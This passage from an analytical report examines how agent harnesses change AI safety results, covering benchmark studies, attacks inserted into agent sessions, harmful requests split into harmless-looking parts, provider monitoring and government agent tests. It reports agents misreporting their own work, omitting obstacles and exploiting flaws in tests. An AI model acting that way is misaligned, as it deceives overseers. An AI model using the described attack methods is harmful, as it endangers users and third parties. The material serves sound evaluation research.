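The multi-agent average combines two opposite changes on BBQ. Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question, while for others the correct answer is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the "unknown" questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those the passage answered. The critic's instructions to look for bias probably caused this by making the models less likely to name anyone.

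Gringras tested such instructions by changing only their wording and keeping the number of calls the same. Telling the models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six, by between 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. A similar instruction about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, so the wording of the harness's instructions affected scores more than the number of calls did.

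### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce did badly largely because the workers didn't receive parts of the original question, such as the answer options. Suppose a passage describes an older and a younger job applicant, and the question asks which of them struggled with the software. The passage doesn't include this information, so the correct choice among the three options is "not enough information". The harness might give a worker only the question "Which applicant is more likely to struggle with software?", without the options, and the worker answers with a stereotype. The final call receives the original question and its options, but it also receives the worker's answer and may adopt it.

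Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. The step that splits the question received answer options in 75 of them, but only 8 of the 423 worker inputs contained any. Gringras then reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions with the options added to every worker's input. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, about two thirds for DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

The 7.3 points also depend on how this harness splits a task. In a check with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, passed the original question to every worker and lost only 4. The sample is small, but the difference is large. To find out whether a bare-model score still applies, a developer could start by reading what each call in the harness receives.

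### The effect of question format

The lost options led Gringras to test how much the format of a question matters. Five models answered 220 questions in two forms, one with answer options and one without. These are the combined results:

| | With options | Open-ended | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
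| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores on the three safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points, which is as much as many harnesses change them. It also changed how the models ranked on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus did better on open-ended questions, scoring 75.0% against 60.0%. Agents mostly work without a list of options, so a multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to their behaviour even before anyone adds a tool.

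Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, while a model judged the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. The drop on MMLU shows that the judge wasn't lenient on every benchmark, but it had different instructions for each one, so it could have been lenient on others.

Gringras's own figures show how sensitive such results are. The format gap on BBQ was 16.2 points in an earlier version of the study, which Gringras summarised in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, but is 4.8 points in the version of 1 October 2026. The earlier post also describes a joint exercise in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes gave one model the same maths test and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they had extracted the answers and how long they had allowed the replies to be.

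### Opposite effects on two models

Averages can also hide differences between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, these shares of answers didn't simply agree with the user:

| Model | Direct API | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
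| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

On sycophancy, map-reduce made Opus worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, while the average across the five models rose by only 0.4. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce had no effect.

Testing through the direct API predicted the models' safety ranking in other deployments better than it predicted their absolute scores. The five models ranked in the same order with ReAct and the multi-agent harness as with the direct API. With map-reduce, Opus fell from first place to third, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 16.

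Gringras looked for an explanation in the questions that the models wrote for their workers. Some questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus included such details for half of the items, and Llama for a quarter. Opus avoided simply agreeing on 18.7% of the items where it included them, compared with 46.0% of the items where it left them out. This suggests that Opus passed the social pressure on to its workers. But Gringras found the pattern after the fact, and the items where Opus included these details may have been harder in other ways.

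### What the comparison leaves out

Every run in Gringras's main comparison ended with an answer to a benchmark question. The models had no tools that could change anything outside the test, no memory of earlier sessions and no long tasks. The study can therefore show whether a harness changes a model's answers, but not whether an agent will make mistakes such as paying the wrong account. It also could not detect failures like those in *The Memory Trap*, where agents became unsafe only after loading notes from earlier sessions. Gringras acknowledges that bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are proxies, and that the study didn't test dangerous knowledge, hacking or deception.

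Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded from the results, map-reduce still lowers the average by 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on that model. Small choices in the software could still have favoured Opus.

The study also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of harness only 0.5%. But the benchmarks differ widely in difficulty, with direct-API scores from 33.8% to 90.8%, while two of the three harnesses changed little about the task, so these figures do not show that harnesses hardly matter.

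### AgentSeer: the same attacks on a model and an agent

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Mind the Gap*, compared attacks on a bare model with attacks on an agent. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and 38 harmful requests that it refused when asked directly. A second model rewrote each request up to four times, using gpt-oss-20b's replies to improve the wording. The rewrites overcame the bare model's refusal for 15 of the 38 requests (39%).

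For the agent tests, the researchers built a sales assistant for an online shop, with six cooperating agents, several tools and a memory. Their software, AgentSeer, split one session into 29 model calls and recorded the full context of each. They could then insert an attack into any call and see how the model replied.

The 15 prompts that had worked on the bare model succeeded, on average, 57% of the time when inserted as a user's message and 40% when inserted as a tool result. Their success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on where they were inserted. Context length, which ranged from about 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, showed no linear relationship with the success of attacks developed inside the agent.

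The drop to 57% doesn't necessarily mean the agent was safer. The researchers selected the 15 prompts because each had succeeded once on the bare model, and some would probably have failed if repeated there. Attacks developed inside the agent lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when the researchers repeated them in exactly the same context. Without a similar repeat on the bare model, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the agent.

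The researchers then took 15 of the requests that had failed against the bare model and developed new attacks inside the agent's contexts. These attacks succeeded 46% of the time after calls that involved tools and 37% of the time after other calls. Wicaksono and colleagues call these vulnerabilities "agentic-only", which seems too strong. The attacker had five rounds against the agent and four against the bare model, and the researchers didn't retry the failed requests on the bare model, where some might also have succeeded.

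The variation between points in the session is more convincing, because the prompts and the model stayed the same. A single refusal rate for gpt-oss-20b would describe few of those 29 contexts accurately. Still, the researchers tested one small model with its reasoning set to low, and they scored harmful text, not harmful actions.

### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

A harness can also divide a harmful task so that no single call contains all of it, much as map-reduce accidentally split ordinary questions. A coding agent may spread its work over many files or give separate pieces to sub-agents, and each piece can look like routine programming. A bare-model test measures whether the model refuses when given the whole request, so even an accurate score may have little bearing on a system that never puts the whole request in one call.

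*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes tests in which researchers asked for malicious code. Putting a model inside a coding agent made the attacks 1.6 times as successful on average, and they succeeded about 75% of the time in projects with several files. At most a third of the outputs ran without changes, so the success rate overstates how often an attacker would get working code. These figures don't isolate the effect of splitting, since a coding agent differs from a chat in many other ways.

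Gringras predicts that harnesses that lose information will also split harmful intent into pieces, but didn't test this on dangerous subjects because the tests could reveal new methods of attack. If the prediction is right, making the model refuse more often on individual calls would help only a little, and some part of the system would need to check the pieces together.

### Is safety a property of the model?

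Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give a more general reason to expect this problem. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In one of their examples, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse every request for a phishing email only if it also refused to write ordinary emails.

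Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They still think safety training has some use, and they accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used. Their essay is mainly about people who misuse AI, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection, which are the packaging company's main worries.

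Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that ruling out either altogether is unhelpful. The exceptions in their essay already allow for this, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with where anyone can judge safety, while Cullen is mostly concerned with where to improve it.

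An agent's safety depends on both the model and the system around it. In Wei and colleagues' tests of office agents, the choice of model greatly affected how often attacks succeeded, but an agent running the most resistant model would still need limits on what it could do. On ClawsBench, Opus 4.6 took unsafe actions only when the harness gave it the guidance it needed to do its work, so its safety score there depended on the harness as well as the model.

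An agent can find missing context for itself, so it can make some judgements that Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model couldn't make. The inbox agent, for example, can look up the supplier's bank account and notice that an invoice names a different one. A model in a chat can't do this unless someone pastes in the details. But the agent depends on its harness for this information, and a criminal who builds a harness can leave it out.

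### Which scores should carry over

Some properties should transfer from the bare model to an agent much better than others. The order below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and no single study has tested all of it.

| Property | How well a bare-model score should carry over | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous knowledge | Well if the model has it, poorly if it seems not to | A harness can add search and tools, but the model keeps what it has learned |
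| Bias and accuracy in answers | Fairly well if each call receives the whole question | The result is still an answer |
| Refusing openly harmful requests | Partly | Tools reduce refusals by very different amounts in different models |
| Sycophancy | Unpredictably | The same harness can move two models in opposite directions |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Poorly, unless the test includes text from third parties | Success depends on where the text enters and what the tools can do |
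| Staying within permissions | Very poorly | A bare model can't take an action that exceeds its permissions |
| Following rules for months | Hardly at all | The failure may need several sessions and stored notes |

Hazardous knowledge is at the top because a positive result carries over to agents better than a negative one. If a model explains over the API how to make something dangerous, an agent built on it has the same knowledge available, unless the deployer adds a filter. A model's inability to explain it is weaker evidence that an agent couldn't, since an agent with a search tool might find the answer. A refusal is even weaker evidence, because the model may already know the answer.

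Gringras's questions about AI facts are a harmless stand-in for this kind of test. None of the three harnesses significantly lowered any model's score on them. But under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average score carried over much better than the individual answers did.

When a model has permission to act, knowing the right answer isn't enough. A model may correctly say that nobody should pay an account that isn't on file. As an agent managing an inbox, it also has to notice, while working through search results and an email thread, that an invoice names such an account, and then withhold the payment.

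*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) tested separately whether nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, knew about a risk, identified it in a particular case and avoided it when acting. More capable models had a slightly smaller gap between knowing and identifying. The gap between identifying and avoiding was almost unrelated to capability, with a rank correlation of −0.06, and DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning didn't close it. Nine models are too few to measure such a correlation precisely, and all of them are now old. Newer models may do better, but testing their knowledge of risks would be a poor way to find out.

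### Why the studies disagree

Gringras found that two harnesses made almost no difference on average, while Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with harmful requests far more often as a browser agent than in chat. Both results can be correct because the studies tested different things. Gringras scored answers to the same questions, and the harnesses mainly gave the models another chance to reason. Kumar and colleagues scored attempted actions, gave the model a browser and worded the agent's tasks differently from the chat requests. Wicaksono and colleagues instead measured how well an attacker could get harmful text out of a model in the middle of a session.

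The harnesses differ just as much. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for agents that act in a physical environment, which found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. Gringras also cites Rosser and Foerster, whose automated search for multi-agent harnesses that make a model safer achieved a 79.4% improvement. A harness built to improve safety, one that accidentally drops half the question and one that adds a calculator have little in common, so an average effect of "scaffolding" wouldn't mean much.

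The comparisons so far cover too few models to estimate with much confidence whether bare-model scores predict how often agents act unsafely, or how models rank against each other on unsafe actions. Most also stop long before an agent has built up notes and habits. A more useful study would give twenty or thirty models the usual bare-model tests, then run all of them as agents in several realistic harnesses, with tools, memory and tasks that last for days. It could then report separately how well the scores predicted the frequency of unsafe actions and the ranking of models.

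## What the model provider can see and stop

Pre-release tests can cover only a few harnesses and a few days of work, so someone also has to monitor agents in use and stop them when something goes wrong. How much of this the model provider can do depends on which parts of the system run on its servers.

### Who holds which part

In the packaging example, the company runs the harness. The provider runs the model, so it receives every request, including the instructions, the supplier's email and any search results, and generates every reply. It doesn't learn whether the bank carried out a payment unless the harness includes this in a later request. The company holds the notes, the permission settings, the log of what the tools did and the password for the bank.

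Other arrangements divide the parts differently. The table shows what each party can technically see and stop. Contracts, privacy settings and data retention periods also affect what each party records in practice.

| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop | What the customer can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer downloads the model and runs everything | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
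| The customer runs the loop and calls a stateless API | Each request and reply | A reply, or all further calls from the account | Any tool call, or the whole loop |
| The customer runs the loop, but the provider stores the conversation | Requests and replies, linked by an identifier | A reply, or all further calls from the account | Any tool call, or the whole loop |
| The provider runs the loop and the customer runs the tools | The session, including whatever the tools return | The session | Any tool call |
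| The provider runs the loop and the tools | The session and what the tools do | Any tool call, or the session | The session, through the provider's controls, and the agent's access to outside accounts |

A provider can filter requests and replies with a classifier, a program (often a small model) that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "cyberattack". If the classifier blocks a reply that contains a tool call, the harness has nothing to execute. Once the reply has reached the company running the harness, the provider can't reverse a payment made through that tool call. Suspending the company's account cuts off only that provider's models, so a harness such as OpenClaw could send its next request to another provider's model.

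The company can act more directly by setting payments to "block" or cancelling the agent's access to the bank. But it has to notice the problem first, and it may be days before anyone looks at the log.

Providers now offer to run more of the loop themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* documentation lists API features such as stored conversations, background runs, compaction and teams of agents. When customers use them, OpenAI gets a more connected record of the agent's work than it would from separate stateless requests. OpenAI sees the most when its own staff use its models. Inside the company, it monitors the full trajectories of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including their reasoning.

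### What Anthropic could learn from its own traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it could follow whole sessions there. The API serves thousands of customers with many kinds of agents, and Anthropic had no reliable way to link their requests into sessions. It therefore took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude score each one separately.

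Each call could still give Claude a good deal of context, including the system instructions and the history. But a request doesn't have to include anything that identifies the other requests in the same run. Compaction removes text that two requests would otherwise share, and a sub-agent may start with its own context. The inbox agent starts a new session for every email, so individual scores could miss a harmful pattern spread over several emails.

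In the Claude Code data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

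Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, since experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more input. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these users were trying to get the work done, and the data can't show how often they would have caught a harmful action, or whether anyone was watching when nobody interrupted.

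### Three figures from single calls

Anthropic reports that 80% of tool calls on its public API came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The true share of supervised actions could be higher or lower than 73%. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always correct when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a message that an agent is moderating contains human text, but the member of the public who wrote it isn't supervising the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds cover only involvement visible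 in the request, however, and Anthropic notes that it can't see whether a customer has people reviewing the agent's work after the API call.

Human involvement was also less common in more complex work, appearing in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample, or one in 125. It is a poor guide to how many agents do something irreversible. If every run took 125 calls and ended with one email to a customer, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every run would include one. Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so the figure heavily reflects long coding runs with many file edits, and software engineering supplied nearly half of the calls. The inbox agent, by contrast, sends an email or makes a payment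 in about one in five calls.

Claude also rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The riskiest group in Anthropic's examples scored 6.0 for risk and involved hiding code that steals API keys in what looks like normal development work. Anthropic believes many such calls came from security tests, but it can't confirm this from the requests. It also can't tell whether the trading software actually placed the orders.

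Privacy rules limit the study further. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations, and their software left out any group of actions that too few customers performed. A dangerous use by a handful of customers would therefore not appear in the results, however often they repeated it. The study is better suited to describing ordinary use than to finding rare misuse. Anthropic may have other systems to find it, but this study doesn't measure them.

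A later Anthropic study builds on the earlier work and covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All the sessions again come from Claude Code, so the study doesn't fill the gap in what Anthropic knows about customers' own agents.

Anthropic calls for research into linking API requests without violating privacy. These aims partly conflict, because a provider that can reconstruct an agent's month of work can also reconstruct the customer's. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring an agent by inspecting the code that runs it. An inspector could see in the packaging company's code that payments need no approval, without waiting for a payment. The provider usually doesn't have this code, so the customer would have to inspect it or let someone else do so.

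Anthropic also argues against requiring people to approve every action, saying this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Most of its evidence comes from programming, where people can run tests and review the code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that other fields may differ. It also sells agents, so such a rule would affect its business. Its finding that experienced users approve less and interrupt more is a poor basis for letting agents make payments without approval, because interrupting an agent after it has paid doesn't recover the money.

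### The same model in a product and through the API

When a provider runs the product, it can add safeguards that a customer doesn't get with the model alone. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has no network access and can edit files only in the user's current workspace, according to the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. Users can loosen these settings. If a command fails inside these limits on a user's own computer, the user can approve running it with full access, according to the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A developer who calls the model directly and writes a new harness has to build such limits separately.

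A test that uses the API may not show how a product behaves. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the test, 14% of the answers about how to vote in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

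The nonprofit says the web version of Claude didn't do clearly better than the API, as it should have if missing safeguards had caused most of Claude's errors. Anthropic's explanation is still possible in principle, because a chat product can search the web or add current election information to the model's input, and the bare API may do neither. Sending the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates could settle the matter.

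In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. Llama 2, for instance, wrote that Californians could vote by text message. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots that rely on them. Even if the chatbots did better, the result mattered for apps that other companies had built on the same models.

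Instructions alone can also make a product behave differently. In November 2026, OpenAI found in two tests that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Those instructions are part of the harness, not the weights. If the packaging company used the same model through the API without writing a similar instruction, its agent might report that it had checked an invoice when the order search had failed.

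Developers can sometimes copy the wording of a provider's system prompt. OpenAI publishes the code of the command-line version of Codex, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes what appears to be its full system prompt for GPT-5.5. The prompt forbids the model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons, apparently because it had been bringing them up too often. Anyone who used GPT-5.5 without this prompt did not get that correction.

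OpenAI handled the difference well in a test of GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. To compare models fairly, it ran them in a generic harness, without the additional protections that Codex and ChatGPT Work users normally have. It reports separately that Astra did better with the default protections on. The first result is more relevant to a customer who builds a simple harness, and the second to a Codex user.

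### A safety claim based on where the model runs

Providers also control where they make a model available. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that this control would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons under an agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The agreement followed a dispute with Anthropic. Claude had been available since late 2024 on defence contractor Palantir's platform, at a cloud security level up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department that prohibited using Claude to spy on Americans or to build weapons that kill without human oversight, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President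 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement the same day.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone). OpenAI argues that its models couldn't power fully autonomous weapons under the agreement, because such weapons would need the model to run on an edge device.

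The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports that someone suggested a similar solution during Anthropic's negotiations. The models would stay in the cloud and might analyse intelligence before an operation, but wouldn't make decisions to kill. Anthropic rejected this. It reasoned that the boundary between cloud and device is "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks that include cloud data centres can now coordinate drones on a battlefield. A drone may be able to work alone, but armed forces will want to keep it connected to the most powerful models. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, notes in its summary of the article that one goal of the Pentagon's cloud programme is to move computing closer to the fighting. The account of the talks comes from a single unnamed source who knew about them, but the technical argument doesn't depend on who made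 it.

The disagreement involves two separate questions: where the model runs and where the control loop closes. The function M can run in a data centre while a machine somewhere else executes the action aₜ and returns the observation oₜ₊₁. The inbox agent already works this way. Its weights stay on the provider's servers, but it makes payments from the company's account without anyone's approval. A weapon is autonomous in the relevant sense if no person decides whether it attacks, wherever the computing takes place.

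| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who decides on the attack | Does cloud-only hosting prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model summarises intelligence for an officer | Cloud | The officer | No |
| The model selects targets and drones attack them automatically | Cloud | No person | No |
| The model selects targets on a drone that has lost its connection | Drone | No person | Yes |

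Slow replies don't rule out the second arrangement. In the robot experiments by Berman and colleagues, the models replied too slowly to keep a legged robot balanced, but a model that takes a few seconds to reply could still choose a target while other software on the drone handles the flying.

OpenAI's argument is partly right. An enemy can jam a drone's connection and cut it off from a model in a distant data centre. This makes cloud models less suitable for fully autonomous weapons, and cloud-only deployment rules out weapons that need OpenAI's model to choose targets offline. But this doesn't show that all fully autonomous weapons need the model on the device.

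Cloud hosting is more convincing as a source of oversight. If OpenAI handed over the weights, it would be in the first row of the table of providers and customers, unable to see or stop anything. Because it runs the model itself, it can read requests, update its classifiers and cut off service. OpenAI says it keeps full control over these safeguards and won't supply models without safety training. It contrasts this with labs that reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That criticism may partly fit Anthropic's earlier arrangement, since Understanding AI reports that Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has fewer guardrails than ordinary Claude.

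The contract adds another layer, but its wording on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's own limit. It says the system won't "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If none of them required it, this clause wouldn't forbid the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't weaken it. The published text dates one of them, a 2023 directive that requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems before deployment, but the clause about human control has no date. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

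On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional language on surveillance, which prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government buys from companies. Anthropic's talks had finally failed over a similar issue, because the department still wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, according to The Atlantic. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, and it planned a working group with AI labs and cloud providers. The additions did not change the weapons clause.

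For weapons, much therefore depends on whether OpenAI can tell how the department uses a reply. A request to pick out the vehicles in an image that match a description could come from an analyst or from software that controls drones. A classifier that sees only the request may not be able to tell which, just as Anthropic couldn't tell whether customers' trades were real. OpenAI's security-cleared engineers and safety researchers may know more, because they will work with the department. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether they can inspect the software that receives the replies, or stop a request before that software gets a reply.

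## How whole systems are tested and regulated

Only the packaging company can see its whole invoice agent, so testing the agent as a whole is up to the company or someone it gives a working copy to.

### What a test must fix and report

A failure rate applies only to the model, harness and conditions that were tested together. The table shows what the company would have to record when testing its agent, and which later changes should lead it to test again.

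| Condition | In the invoice agent's test | Test again if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | The provider replaces the version |
| Harness | Version of the code, including when it compacts | The code builds inputs, summarises or splits tasks differently |
| Instructions | The full text | Anyone rewords them |
| Tools | Order search, email, payments | The company adds a tool or connects an old one to new data |
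| Permissions | Payments on "always allow", but only to accounts on file | The company loosens a limit |
| Memory at the start | Some runs with no notes, others with six months of real notes | The agent starts keeping a new kind of note |
| Length of run | 800 emails, about a month's worth | The agent will run for much longer |
| Attempts | Each hostile email 50 times | Attackers could try more often |
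| Human involvement | Nobody approves payments, and the bookkeeper reads the log on Fridays | The bookkeeper stops reading it |
| Scoring | Forbidden payment calls, money that leaves the account, and ordinary invoices paid correctly | The company changes what it forbids |

The scoring needs all three parts. A test that counted only money leaving the account would miss the forbidden calls that the payment tool blocked, and the company might discover them only when the block failed. Without the third part, an agent that never paid anyone would get a perfect score.

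Even a small change to a system's instructions may justify a new test. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, showed four models examples of reckless financial advice and then asked about unrelated matters, such as a child's allergic reaction. With ordinary instructions, 0% to 6% of the answers were harmful or misleading. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models to follow the pattern of the examples, the rates were 11% to 83%. Most of these models are old, and each rate comes from only 18 answers. Still, a developer could easily add a similar sentence to keep an agent consistent.

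The company also has to decide how many emails to test. If the agent fails on each email with probability p, the chance of n emails without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To be 95% confident that the agent mishandles fewer than one email in 1,000, the company therefore needs about 3,000 test emails in a row without a failure, which is almost four months of its mail. It could save time by running several copies of the agent in parallel, but no copy would build up four months of notes, and the test could miss failures that take that long to develop. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the test emails resemble real ones.

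Testers also have to check how the agent got its results. An invoice agent told to clear the overdue list could mark unpaid invoices as paid. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model can seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The US standards agency, NIST, searched records of past agent tests for such cases. One type is "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information about the answer that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. People confirmed each case that NIST reported, but its search tool may have missed others.

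### A joint test by South Korea and Singapore

Governments have started to work out how to test agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise by a network of government institutes from countries including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking, and aimed mainly to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

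South Korea and Singapore followed it with a test of twelve ordinary office tasks, none of which involved an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. In one task, the agent had to schedule a meeting with another firm and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting, without revealing that its own company was considering suing that firm.

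The two institutes shared the tasks and scoring criteria, but each built its own harness and tools. They ran three unnamed models ten times on each task. A fourth model played the user and also judged the runs, using 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Combining the results for all twelve tasks gives these shares of runs:

| Model | Harness | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
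| A | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A | South Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B | South Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
| C | South Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

Many runs were correct but unsafe. In one task, a pushy customer whose laptop was late asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to disclose. In Singapore's harness, models A and C did the task correctly in all ten runs but failed at least one safety criterion each time. Model B met every safety criterion.

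Model B did better in Singapore's harness. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because Singapore left out runs that hit its step limit. Counting those runs as failures lowers B's score from 48% to 46%, still well above its 33% in the other harness. The remaining gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it could be chance. Models A and C scored about the same in both harnesses on the combined measure.

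An agent can also seem safe because it never reached the risky step. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent hadn't done what the criterion was about, such as sending an email. This happened for 19% of model C's safety criteria on the Korean tasks in the Korean harness. The model judge sometimes got this wrong. It praised one agent for protecting the secrets in some reports when the agent had read only the reports' titles. A human reviewer pointed out that the agent's ability to remove the secrets hadn't been tested.

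The agents' reports of their own work were also unreliable. One told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account and then reported that it hadn't revealed them. Another claimed to see confirmation of a flight payment while the page still showed the payment form, and then added the flights to a real calendar.

Even the simulated user affected the results. When one agent said it couldn't find a flight reservation, the model playing the user made up a confirmation number, and the run continued with false information. A test report therefore needs to describe what the simulated user knew and could do.

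### What companies publish about their agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They found that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though one of their case studies counts only two. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30, and documented outside testing for only three.

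Staufer told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model, although important behaviour comes from "the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers could point to the model's system card without testing the agents.

The Index covers only what companies disclose. Some may have tested their agents without publishing the results, though customers can't use unpublished results to choose an agent. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries, and the figures are almost a year old.

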